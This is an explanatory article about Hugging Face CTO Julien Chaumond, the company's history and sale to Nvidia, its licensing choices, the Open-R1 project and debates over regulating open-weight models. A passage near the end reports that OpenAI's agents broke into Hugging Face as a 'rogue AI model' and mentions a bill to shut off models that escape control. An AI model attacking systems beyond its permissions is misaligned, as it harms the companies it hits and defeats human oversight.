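# Julien Chaumond on open-source AI and its regulation

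## Who is Julien Chaumond, and what did he build at Hugging Face?

Julien Chaumond is a French engineer and the chief technology officer of Hugging Face, which runs the largest website for sharing artificial intelligence models. He co-founded the company in 2016 with Clément Delangue, now its chief executive, and Thomas Wolf, its chief scientist. Users of the site, called the Hub, upload models, datasets and small applications for others to download, much as programmers share code on GitHub. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion. Delangue does most of the public speaking, while Chaumond has worked mainly on the products and defends open models mostly in short posts.

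An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Training adjusts the weights, often billions of them, and afterwards anyone who has them can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Outsiders send in text and get text back, and the developer can raise the price, change the model or cut a customer off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machine without asking the developer again. Open-source AI in the strict sense also includes the code and the information about the training data that people need to study, change and rebuild the model, under a licence that lets them do so. Many people say "open source" when only the weights are available. Someone with just the weights can use and adjust a model, but cannot find out what went into it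 or repeat the training.

### From chatbot to model-sharing site

Chaumond worked in France's economy ministry before Hugging Face, according to *Open-Sourcing the Future of AI*, Eifling's 2023 profile of Delangue. The profile was published by Sequoia, a venture capital firm that invested in Hugging Face. A page of personal notes titled *Julien Chaumond* adds that he studied applied mathematics at École Polytechnique, one of France's elite engineering schools, earned a master's degree in electrical engineering and computer science at Stanford, worked as a programmer at the start-up Stupeflix, and co-founded Glose, a social e-book company. Only the notes mention the degrees and start-ups, so those details deserve less trust than the ministry post, which both sources mention.

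Hugging Face's three founders took an online Stanford engineering class together, in a study group of about three dozen people. Chaumond and Delangue had already been friends for years, and Wolf, a scientist who had become a patent lawyer, played in a band with Chaumond. By the end of the class, Eifling writes, Chaumond and Delangue had invited Wolf to work with them.

According to Digital Journal's *Hugging Face, the French start-up that became AI's warehouse* (2026), the founders set up in New York, where Delangue already lived, to build a conversational AI mainly for teenagers. Delangue told Eifling that Siri and Alexa, the assistants of the day, were "extremely boring". A bot that could chat about anything needed several models working together: one to extract information from a message, another to judge its mood, and another to write the answer. Each model needed data that somebody had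 to find, label and host, so the founders spent their first years building machine-learning infrastructure. That infrastructure proved more valuable than the bot, although the bot's users exchanged over a billion messages.

Hugging Face changed direction after Google released BERT in October 2018. BERT is a language model that learns from ordinary text without human labels, but its code ran only on TensorFlow, Google's software framework. Within a week the Hugging Face team had a version running on PyTorch, a rival framework, and put it on GitHub for anyone to use or modify. Pat Grady, a partner at Sequoia, called this "a watershed moment" for the field, though as an investor he may be overstating its importance. Developers took to the code, and the company shifted its focus from its iPhone chatbot to developers, according to a CNBC story that Newsio reposted.

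The BERT code grew into Transformers, a library named after the network design underlying BERT. It gives many different models the same few commands, which is dull but extremely useful. Because the library loads models by name, it also needed somewhere to find them, and the Hub became that place.

### What happens when someone shares a model

The page for IBOU's *ArseneLupin-mini-v1.0*, an obscure little classification model that works in English and French, shows the usual parts.

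The publisher begins by creating a repository, in effect a folder that keeps its own history. It follows the conventions of Git, the version-control system that programmers use for code, so each upload becomes a "commit" with its own identifier, and anyone can go back to an earlier one. The publisher then uploads the weights, a configuration file that describes the network (how many layers it has and how wide they are) and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that the model reads. Git works poorly with files of many gigabytes, so Hugging Face keeps the weights in separate storage and leaves only a pointer in the repository. A "xet" label beside the file list on IBOU's page marks that storage system, which came from XetHub, a start-up that joined Hugging Face in 2024. The system splits files into chunks and stores only the new ones, which saves space when two versions of a file are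 largely the same.

Next the publisher writes a model card, a plain text file that explains what the model is for, how it performs and where it fails. The Hub turns a short header in the file into searchable tags, including one for the licence. IBOU chose Apache 2.0, which allows anyone to use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the notices. Because the publisher fills in the card, it can be thorough or nearly empty. A model with a permissive licence may still not be open source in the strict sense, since a publisher can release weights under Apache 2.0 without giving any account of the training data.

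Some publishers add a gate that requires visitors to log in, share their contact details and accept the publisher's conditions before they can download anything. The publisher can approve requests automatically or one at a time. The gate controls only the download. After that, only the licence restricts how someone uses the weights, and the publisher would have to enforce it through ordinary legal means.

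To load a model with Transformers, a developer writes one line of code containing the repository's name. The library fetches the configuration file, picks the code for that network design, downloads the weights to a local folder and loads them into the network. Careful developers also specify a particular commit, so that a later upload can't change their results without their noticing. Once downloaded, the model runs without any contact with Hugging Face, so it also works offline.

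### Chaumond's own part

It is unclear how much of this Chaumond built himself. The personal notes describe him as someone who "shows up in the commit history, not the keynote" and give him much of the credit for making Transformers work in real products, but they don't point to any particular code. That may well be right, though people often say similar things about chief technology officers.

His Hugging Face profile is a more reliable source, because it lists the articles his account has published. The earliest, from about 2020, is a tutorial on training a new language model from scratch with Transformers and Tokenizers, the company's library for splitting up text. Later articles announce storage regions, which let customers choose where in the world their files are stored, and that XetHub was joining the company. Several posts from early 2025 introduce Inference Providers, outside companies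 that run Hub models on their own servers for people who lack the hardware. In April 2026, according to the aggregator gentic.news, he announced a transfer of Safetensors, the company's file format for model weights.

Announcing a feature is weaker evidence that Chaumond built it than writing its code would be, and company posts of this kind often have several authors. Still, most of the posts are about where files are stored, how they are transferred and who runs them, as one would roughly expect from the person responsible for the Hub as a working system. On the same profile, Chaumond describes his interest as "building products to propel communities fwd".

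Hugging Face's open libraries had a large following well before the company became famous. *Episode 19* is a podcast interview with Chaumond from when the company had raised a little over $60 million. In it, Robby and Tim listed Transformers at 59,000 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like. Datasets, a library for loading training data, had 13,000 stars, and Tokenizers had 5,000.

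In 2023 Eifling counted some 200,000 public models on the Hub. By September 2026 NVIDIA put the total at more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, with more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies using the site. That is a fifteenfold rise in models in about three years, but the count should be read with caution because it includes format conversions, slight adjustments of other people's models and pages like IBOU's, which has no likes. The company is small, with 250 people, and has made six small acquisitions, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face built a $4.5 billion empire on free AI models*. Wolf said in that article that the company looks for small, very talented firms that share its open-source culture.

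### Running models at home

The team behind llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, joined Hugging Face in 2026 and matters more than its size suggests. Georgi Gerganov released the program in March 2023, just after Meta published LLaMA, a family of models whose original code required Nvidia hardware. In his notes to the first version, Gerganov wrote that the goal was to run the model on a MacBook with "4-bit quantization", and that he had hacked the program together in an evening and had no idea whether it worked correctly.

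Quantization means storing each weight with fewer digits. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. At 4 bits it takes up about 3.5, which fits in a laptop's memory, though the model loses some accuracy. In practice, this determines whether people who don't own a data centre can run the model.

Gerganov's company, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face in February 2026. Developers usually release a new model in the form that Transformers expects, and someone then has to convert the weights to llama.cpp's own format, GGUF, and often reimplement the network design in llama.cpp's code. *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* (Willison, 2026) quotes the joint announcement, which set two aims: nearly "single-click" integration with Transformers, and better packaging for casual users. With that integration, new models might work on home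 machines from the day of release. Willison, a programmer who has followed local models since the first llama.cpp release, was optimistic, chiefly because he thinks Hugging Face has looked after Transformers well.

Those were aims, but the packaging at least is now simple. IBOU's page lists one command that installs llama.cpp and a second that downloads the model from the Hub and starts it on the user's own computer, with a web page where the user can type prompts.

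### The sale to Nvidia

On 3 September 2026, Hugging Face and Nvidia announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. Seven months earlier, Hugging Face had taken in the program that let LLaMA run without Nvidia's chips. About $11.9 billion of the price goes to shareholders, and up to $1 billion pays for shares meant to keep employees from leaving. The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of roughly $150 million. Estrada (2026) concluded that Nvidia was paying more for the company's position at the centre of open AI than for its present business.

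The sale was a change of course for Hugging Face. In late 2025 it had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, at a $7 billion valuation, to stay independent, according to a Financial Times report that Artificial Studio (2026), an AI vendor's blog, summarises. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in the announcement that this time Delangue had come to him. Artificial Studio also reports that all three founders will move to Nvidia with the rest of the staff. No statement by Chaumond about the sale can be found.

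Huang promised that the Hub would stay open to everyone. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks executives' promises, splits the pledge into four. Three are in the notice that Nvidia filed with the US securities regulator: the platform stays open, people can keep uploading and downloading the models they choose, and makers of rival chips keep their support. The fourth is that nobody will have to use Nvidia's computers to build on the Hub or deploy from it. The tracker treats the fourth as Huang's personal promise because he posted it on his own account and the filing omits it, but the same sentence also appears in the announcement on Nvidia's company blog. Even so, a filing informs investors and is not a contract with the Hub's users. "Support" for rival chips could also mean anything from equal treatment to poorly maintained code. The tracker proposes a sensible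 test, which is whether people can still upload, download and serve a model built for AMD or Intel chips on equal terms a year after the deal closes.

American antitrust officials have similar worries. In late October, Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, relayed a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to hurt its rivals. An older investigation into how Nvidia sells its chips and invests in other firms is also under way. The department declined to comment.

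Huang then resigned on 11 November. The board reinstated him on 23 November, and he returned to work on 1 December. Delangue said that the upheaval had not derailed the sale, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). As of 4 December, Nvidia and Hugging Face still expected to close the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators clear it.

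## What does he mean by open AI, and how has he practised it?

Chaumond has written little about why AI should be open. His longest available explanation since 2023 concerns a software licence, and much of the rest consists of one- or two-line comments on other people's work. His idea of openness is easier to see in what he praises and in one decision his company made and then reversed.

### His own words

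In a post on X on 24 April 2026, Chaumond (2026) wrote only that there would be "a few very interesting weeks for open versus closed AI". He didn't name a model or say which side he expected to gain. He divided AI into open and closed, with no separate category for a model with public weights and secret training data.

His comments on the Hub are just as short and as relaxed about definitions. In remarks that seem to date from around early 2024, Chaumond thanked WizardLM, a group that published adjusted versions of open-weight models, for "advancing AI for all of us". He was also pleased to see more satellite data "in the open for the whole community". In late 2024 he posted a "wow" on Hugging Face about INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion weights that volunteers and companies trained together on 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text and code. He praises open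 data and shared training as well as open weights, and he doesn't seem to mind much which of them a project offers.

In each of these cases, somebody has given other developers something to build with. Chaumond talked the same way in an older interview with DagsHub, a company that hosts machine-learning projects, where he called it "super humbling" to have so many talented people enjoying what Hugging Face makes. This is a programmer's fairly narrow case for openness. Jensen Huang went further when NVIDIA announced the purchase of Hugging Face. Citing an open letter that he had co-signed, he argued that open weights spread AI leadership across companies, institutions and communities, and that they spare start-ups and universities from training every model from scratch. Chaumond may well agree with all of that, but the argument is Huang's, and Huang sells the chips that those start-ups and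 universities would need.

Chaumond once replied "e/acc" with a grinning emoji. The term is short for effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible and mostly opposes regulating it. The emoji suggests he was probably joking, but without the rest of the conversation, the reply could also be read as a declaration of support.

### The licence that Hugging Face tried and dropped

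Chaumond gave reasons in April 2024, when Hugging Face restored open-source status to text-generation-inference (TGI), a program that runs language models for many users at once.

A language model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to read through the weights for each one. Reading 14 gigabytes of weights to produce one token for one user is very wasteful, because the same pass could serve dozens of users. TGI therefore groups requests into batches and lets new requests join between tokens, so they don't have to wait for the whole batch to finish. A company that does this well can serve many more customers with each chip, so software like TGI directly affects the profit of anyone who sells access to models.

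Hugging Face first published TGI under Apache 2.0, so any cloud company could take the code and sell a service that ran on it. In July 2023 the company announced that version 1.0 would come under its own licence, the Hugging Face Optimized Inference License (HFOIL). In the announcement, *Text-Generation-Inference v1.0+ new license*, Hugging Face engineer OlivierDehaene wrote that HFOIL was "not a true open source license", because anyone who wanted to sell a hosted service built on TGI would now need a separate agreement. Researchers, hobbyists and companies that used TGI only internally could carry on as before. A public database of software licences lists HFOIL as "source-available", the usual term for code that everyone can read but not everyone can use freely.

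Chaumond later said the aim was to protect Hugging Face's commercial products from "companies with bigger means than we do", which could host an exact copy of its cloud services. That is a reasonable worry for a small company. But Dehaene's notice listed Amazon, Microsoft and IBM products among those already using TGI through partnerships, and he promised that the partners' customers would see no change. Some of the largest companies that could have copied the services were therefore already partners, and much of the burden fell on hosts without a deal.

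A company that releases code under Apache 2.0 cannot later withdraw permission to use it, so version 0.9.4, the last before the change, stayed free for everyone. Anyone could copy it and develop the copy separately, which programmers call forking.

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, made its copy on 2 August 2023, according to a listing on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. A week later, in *Fork of Text Generation Inference*, Borisov (2023) announced another for DeepInfra, a hosting company of the kind that the new licence, HFOIL, was meant to charge. He said the licence was "restrictive for our use cases" and promised to keep the fork under Apache 2.0 and accept outside contributions.

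Carnegie Mellon University's Language Technologies Institute forked TGI even though it had no hosting business to protect. Its researchers mainly wanted to change the code faster and control its development. They also wrote that they understood Hugging Face's reasons but did not want their own contributions "locked behind a restrictive license". HFOIL did not restrict research, but they objected to what would happen to the code they contributed.

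The forks did not clearly beat the original. By mid-September 2023 Scale AI's fork had 23 stars and had itself been forked once, and its developers had last added code on 11 September. A fork needs people to maintain it, and most companies prefer to leave that work to others. Hosts could also use vLLM, a rival program that Berkeley researchers had released under Apache 2.0 a month before the licence change.

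On 8 April 2024 Chaumond, posting as julien-c (2024), announced that TGI was "fully open-source again". Text-embeddings-inference, a sister program that turns text into searchable lists of numbers, also returned to Apache 2.0. Chaumond explained, in a statement Willison (2024) copied on his weblog the same day, that the experiment "wasn't successful". He said the licence had brought in no extra business by itself and "did hamper or at least complicate the community contributions", because any departure from the standard licences creates legal uncertainty.

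Uncertainty about a new licence can discourage contributors. A programmer at a large company can usually contribute to an Apache 2.0 project without asking anyone, since the company's lawyers approved that licence years ago. With a new licence, somebody has to read it and decide what counts as a "hosted or managed service", and many people will not bother. That review is needed even if the terms are generous, as HFOIL's mostly were.

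Dehaene had written in 2023 that TGI was "not meant as a community-driven project". Hugging Face had expected to rely mostly on its own engineers, unlike with Transformers, but nine months later Chaumond was describing lost contributions as a drawback.

The episode is only suggestive as evidence about business. Chaumond gave no figures for licences sold or contributions lost. Hugging Face was also trying to charge for a program while a recent version of it was still free, which is hard under any licence. A company that had used a restrictive licence from the start might have done better. Hugging Face also earns money from hosting and paid accounts, so it gains when more people use its free tools and can give up licence income more easily than a firm with nothing else to sell.

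The return to Apache 2.0 lasted. Star History's *huggingface/text-generation-inference* still listed the project under that licence in April 2026. But the return did not make TGI the leading option. Hugging Face had put TGI into maintenance mode in December 2025 and was pointing users to alternatives, including vLLM.

We can infer little from this about whether companies should release powerful models. TGI is a tool for running models and adds nothing to their capabilities. Chaumond's main reason for reopening it was that outsiders improve shared code by sending in corrections. They can't correct weights in the same way, because nobody can read through several billion numbers, find a mistake and send back a fix. Outsiders do make adjusted versions of a model, which can be very useful to other people, but the original developer may get little in return for a training run that cost millions.

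TGI's licence is separate from the licences of the models it runs. Hugging Face's release notes for TGI 2.0, *TGI is back to Apache 2.0!*, advertised support for Command R+, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, which had published the weights for non-commercial use only. A business could now sell a service based on TGI without asking Hugging Face, but it still needed Cohere's permission to offer that model.

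### DeepSeek R1 and the missing recipe

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long stretch of working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. DeepSeek let anyone download the weights, sell services based on them and train other models on R1's output. It also published a paper on its method, but not the training data or code.

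Within days of R1's release, Hugging Face engineers started Open-R1, a project to make a fully open copy of the model with all of its components available. Elie Bakouch, who co-led the project, disputed DeepSeek's description of R1 as open source, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face wants to reverse-engineer DeepSeek’s R1 reasoning model* (2025). He wanted more than the freedom to use a model, which is a stricter standard than Chaumond applies in his short posts. Open-R1 is the work of Bakouch and his colleagues, and no comment by Chaumond on R1 can be found.

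To see what they had to rebuild, it helps to know roughly how DeepSeek made R1. The company began with a large language model that it had already trained on ordinary text, and gave it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers. A program scored each answer, and the training then made the better answers in the group more likely and the worse ones less likely. The size of the push depends on how far an answer's score r lies from the group's average:

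advantage = (r − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the scores are the same and the model learns nothing from the problem. The choice of problems therefore matters a great deal, and DeepSeek did not release the ones it used.

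DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by trial and error from the start, and the model reasoned well but wrote messily and mixed languages. The company first trained R1 on some well-written examples, then alternated between more examples and more trial and error. Finally, it trained several much smaller models on traces from R1, a process called distillation.

The Open-R1 team planned to work through this in reverse order of difficulty, starting with the easiest part:

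1. Collect good reasoning traces from R1 and use them to reproduce DeepSeek's small distilled models.
2. Reproduce the trial-and-error training behind R1-Zero, which meant assembling new large sets of problems in mathematics, reasoning and code.
3. Take a plain language model through the whole sequence, from worked examples to trial and error, and end up with a reasoning model.

In March 2025 Thomas Wolf told Tech Brew (2025) that Open-R1 had grown from "a temporary weekend project to a long-term plan for now, at least". He said the team had set out to test whether DeepSeek's claims were true, and had quickly found that they were. This is a good argument for open weights, since outsiders can't run that sort of check on a closed lab's files. But while the weights let outsiders confirm that R1 scores as well as DeepSeek reported, somebody has to carry out the published method to confirm that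 it is enough to produce such a model.

The team finished the first step in May 2025. It released 350,000 verified reasoning traces, covering mathematics, code and science, and a model with 7 billion weights trained on them, OpenR1-Distill-7B. In mathematics, verifying a trace means checking its final answer against the known one. The engineers compared their model with DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

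| Test | OpenR1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek's distilled 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 (varied mathematics problems) | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 39.4 | 37.4 |

That is close to a tie. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a 1.4-point lead means very little. DeepSeek's lead on MATH-500 is larger, at about 22 problems out of 500. But anyone can now download the traces, see what the small model learned from, remove the parts they dislike and train it again, which isn't possible with DeepSeek's version.

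But the traces came from R1, so step one showed only that a small model can learn to reason from a large one that already does, and that outsiders can reproduce this part of DeepSeek's work. It did not show how to produce the large model, which was the part that had surprised people. The small model also began as a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which had not published its training data either. Hugging Face's addition is therefore open, but it depends on two models that are open only in their weights.

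The engineers do not appear to have announced that they finished steps two and three. They did publish code for trial-and-error training and several sets of problems, so they hadn't abandoned those steps at the outset, but the work seems to have ended sooner than planned. That is understandable, since training a model with 671 billion weights, as R1 has, is very expensive. Still, the fully open duplicate that the project set out to make does not seem to exist.

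Whatever Bakouch thought of the label, R1's open weights were enough to set off a wave of releases by other companies. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* reported that Baidu went from no releases on the Hub in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent increased theirs eight- or ninefold.

### How open are the models on the Hub?

No 2026 count of the Hub's models by licence can be found. The total of more than 3 million models includes those under every kind of licence and those whose publishers chose none. A missing licence matters because, under ordinary copyright law, being able to download a file does not automatically give people permission to change or sell it.

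A licence count is a limited measure of openness, since it would put R1 in the same category as an MIT-licensed model whose developers had published all their training data. Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face drew a more useful distinction in a 2025 PyCon DE talk, *The Future of AI*. He placed open-weight models between closed and fully open ones, and called them "somewhat a black box".

Most models on the Hub are probably in that middle group at best. The many adjusted and converted copies mostly come from a few popular models, whose developers seldom publish their training data. Someone who adjusts one of these models can publish all of their own data and code, as the Open-R1 team did, but can't supply what the original developer didn't publish.

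## What do he and Hugging Face object to in regulation and in closed labs' terms?

Laws can stop developers from publishing model weights, and closed labs' terms can stop customers from using a model for certain kinds of work. Hugging Face has written to governments about AI rules dozens of times. Chaumond's clearest comment is a single word about a closed lab's terms.

### The reciprocity licence

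Closed labs commonly forbid customers from using a model's output to build a competing model. Under such terms, the Open-R1 engineers could not have published R1's reasoning traces for others to train on.

In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the closed Claude models, restricted the use of its newest model for research on building language models. Mark Saroufim, an engineer known for his work on PyTorch, proposed a "Researcher Reciprocity License", based on the idea that a lab that wants to use researchers' work should let researchers use its models in return. Chaumond endorsed the idea in one word.

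Saroufim's proposed licence would probably not achieve much, though the complaint behind it is easy to understand, since every closed lab has built on published papers and free code. A licence can set conditions because copyright forbids copying without permission. Copyright protects the wording of a paper or the code of a program, but not the ideas in them, so engineers who read about a new training method and write their own code for it don't need a licence. The proposal could bind a lab that copied code directly, but most of what labs take from research is ideas.

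Copyright doesn't help much with a model's outputs either. American law requires a human author, so text that a model writes by itself generally belongs to nobody. A lab can still enforce its ban on training against a customer who accepted its terms, but it has a much weaker case against a stranger who found the same text on a public website. Even so, labs have more control than researchers do, because nobody gets access to a closed model without accepting the contract. Researchers could require a contract from every reader, but then they would no longer be publishing their work openly.

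A reciprocity licence would also create the same kind of legal uncertainty that Chaumond blamed for hampering contributions to TGI. It would not be an open-source licence in the usual sense either, since the accepted definition does not let a licence exclude particular groups or purposes. Chaumond may have meant only that the complaint was fair, but his one-word comment is too little to be sure.

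### Chaumond and the regulators

Chaumond doesn't appear to have posted about the EU AI Act, SB 1047 (a 2024 California bill on the safety of very large models) or the American proposals of 2026. His "e/acc" reply might suggest that he opposes them all. His membership of a Hugging Face group called "open/ acc", apparently a play on the same slogan, is very weak evidence of this, because his profile shows more than fifty groups, including a running club in Paris.

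The same profile has better evidence on the other side. In 2023 his account published an article announcing that France's data protection agency, the CNIL, had selected Hugging Face for its "enhanced support" programme. The CNIL enforces European privacy law in France, and its staff help companies in the programme comply. Privacy law is awkward for a company that hosts models because a model can memorise personal details from its training text, and they are very hard to remove from the weights afterwards. In October 2023 Hugging Face also answered the CNIL's questionnaire on how the law should apply to AI models.

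The article shows that Chaumond was willing to advertise his company's cooperation with a regulator, which someone who objected to regulation in principle would be unlikely to do. It doesn't show that he likes privacy law, because free advice from a regulator and the publicity are both useful to a small company.

### What Hugging Face has told governments

The company's position is much better documented. Delangue set it out before the science committee of the US House of Representatives in June 2023, and was more favourable to rules than one might expect. In *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue*, Delangue (2023) argued that access to models and training data lets outsiders audit systems, find risks and develop safeguards. His example was watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in a model's text so that software can later recognise it. Researchers at the University of Maryland had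 tested the technique on OPT, a language model Meta had released.

He also conceded that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors". In his view, all AI systems, open or closed, needed detailed documentation and better risk evaluation, and developers should build safeguards alongside the systems. He asked for more money for NIST, the American standards agency, and for computing resources that universities and small companies could use. He also recommended licences that forbid harmful uses, although such licences are not strictly open source.

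Delangue had a competitive reason to like documentation rules. He cited a Stanford study that scored developers against a draft of the EU AI Act. Anthropic and several others got less than 25%, while BigScience, an open research project led by Hugging Face, was the only one above 75%. The Hub already held 250,000 model cards, so a law requiring documentation would have meant little extra work for Hugging Face and more for its closed competitors.

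Hugging Face lists about three dozen submissions and other policy documents since 2022. It commented on the proposed EU AI Act in July 2023, and later on all three drafts of the code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply. It published a guide to the Act for open-source developers. In the United States, it commented on a proposed reporting requirement for developers of advanced models in October 2024, and contributed to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in March 2025. This detailed work on the rules suggests that the company does not oppose all regulation.

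GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, which introduced a coalition's policy paper, warned that the EU AI Act might treat "upstream" projects, meaning the shared code and models that others build on, as if they were finished commercial products. A volunteer who publishes a component doesn't know who will use it or for what, and so can't do the paperwork that makes sense for a company selling a medical device. The final Act partly met this objection by sparing developers of open-source models some of the documentation, except for the most powerful models.

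By mid-2026, the American debate covered bans as well as paperwork. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Xu listed an executive order on reviewing AI models, a proposal in Congress for further legislation, and an order that barred foreign nationals anywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Reports emerged on 20 July that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models.

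Four days later 25 companies and organisations, including Hugging Face, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026, NVIDIA's copy). They argued that open weights create competition among cloud and chip companies as well as model developers, and save customers from depending on one supplier. They admitted that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Even so, they wanted the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

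The letter's signatories also defended distillation as a normal way to improve models. They wrote that governments should address unlawful copying from closed models through narrow legal and commercial measures, without restricting the technique itself. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found this the one surprising part of the letter. This part is also the closest to Chaumond's objection to the labs' terms, but the signatories were asking lawmakers not to restrict distillation, which would still leave labs free to restrict it by contract.

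The letter is less demanding than Delangue's testimony. It does not call for mandatory documentation or for risk evaluation before release. With 25 signatories, it was bound to be a compromise, so the difference may not mean that Hugging Face had changed its position.

Delangue's statements that summer were mixed. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, he called for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*. But he did not go as far as supporting a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security slow down or shut off a model that had escaped control. By 17 September, he was arguing that existing cyber laws were probably enough to govern AI, Bolt (2026) reported in *Even After an AI Cyberattack*. These views can be consistent if he wants one new reporting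 duty and would otherwise rely on ordinary laws against hacking. But in 2023 he had also wanted documentation and risk evaluation for all AI systems, which laws against hacking do not require.

### Amodei's answer

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Some people accused it of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), writing that the company had "never advocated for a ban". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

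His larger worry is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger AI than America's and use it for military superiority or repression. That could happen whether or not the weights are public, and the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret. His other worry is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that the models will not behave as intended. He thinks open weights may well make this worse, because nobody can monitor their use or take them back. But stopping American businesses from using them would not help, since those businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

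Anthropic therefore supports three other measures:

1. Keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and stop the smuggling.
2. Deter distillation on an industrial scale, which lets Chinese labs build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
3. Require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed.

Critics said this was effectively a ban. The full headline of Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) continues "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, also treated Amodei's position as effectively a ban.

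The first two measures would reduce the supply of open-weight models. Amodei acknowledges that many of the companies doing the distilling publish their weights, so slowing them down would leave everyone else with fewer or weaker models to download. This would hurt Hugging Face's users, though chip controls would apply equally to a Chinese lab that kept its weights secret.

The testing requirement is harder to judge. Suppose testers find that a model gives useful help with making a dangerous virus. The developer of a closed model can pass the test by filtering the answers and watching for suspicious customers. The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse, but anyone who downloads the weights can undo that training. Unless the developer can remove the knowledge itself, the closed model will pass and the open one will fail the same test. Amodei mentions research on training models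 in separable parts that might solve this, and says that tests should determine how risky open models are.

So for models with dangerous capabilities, the requirement could work as a ban on releasing weights. But if the threshold is where Amodei seems to want it, the requirement would leave nearly all of the 3 million models on the Hub unaffected. He speaks well of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The disagreement is therefore mostly about where to set the threshold and who can change it. That will matter more as open models improve. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models closely, considers it inevitable that an open model will soon match Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and expects this to increase support for a ban.

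Amodei also says that testing would have to be global and would need China's agreement. Without it, American developers would face a testing requirement that their Chinese competitors did not, and people could still download untested Chinese models.

### Is it regulatory capture?

Behind much of this is the suspicion that closed labs use safety to get rid of competitors. Turing Post, introducing an interview with Delangue, says that the conversation covered "why safety can be used as cover for business interests". Chaumond doesn't seem to have set out the argument himself. Put together from what defenders of open models usually say, it goes roughly like this:

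1. Complying with AI rules costs money, and small developers can afford it least.
2. Developers of open-weight models can't comply with some rules at all, such as a duty to monitor users or withdraw a faulty model.
3. Closed labs would gain from such rules, and they are the ones asking for them.
4. So the rules are there to protect closed labs, and lawmakers should reject them.

The first premise is true of a badly designed rule. If an audit costs $1 million, it adds 0.5% to the cost of a model that took $200 million to train, but it triples the cost of a university's $500,000 model. Lawmakers can avoid this by setting a cost threshold. The final version of SB 1047 covered only new models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the university would not have needed the audit.

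Small developers could still lose out indirectly. In Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models*, the more important question was what would happen to open-weight models above the bill's compute threshold. A start-up can't train a model like that, but it may depend on one that Meta gives away, and it suffers if Meta stops. This makes the second premise the more serious one. Whether it holds depends on the wording of each law. An open developer can write documentation and submit to tests as easily as anyone else, but can't recall a model that other people have already copied.

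The third premise fits the facts less well. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, while Anthropic gave it qualified support. When the open letter first appeared in July 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model (one of the most capable available), which suggested a division by commercial interest. By 3 August, however, Microsoft's page for the letter counted more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Their signatures don't prove goodwill, since signing a letter takes little effort and OpenAI and Google also publish some open-weight models, but they make it hard to treat the closed labs as a single lobby.

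Even for Anthropic, the evidence of regulatory capture is mixed. Washington had pulled the company's Fable 5 model a month before the letter, which suggests that Anthropic had limited influence over its regulator. Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that Anthropic had then argued much the same case as the letter's signatories. Amodei also rejected the ban on Chinese models, even though he said it would protect American AI companies from competition. But rules against distillation would directly protect Anthropic's products, and Interconnects calls the current distillation debate regulatory capture. This is probably the strongest argument for the accusation, although Amodei's worry about China could also be sincere.

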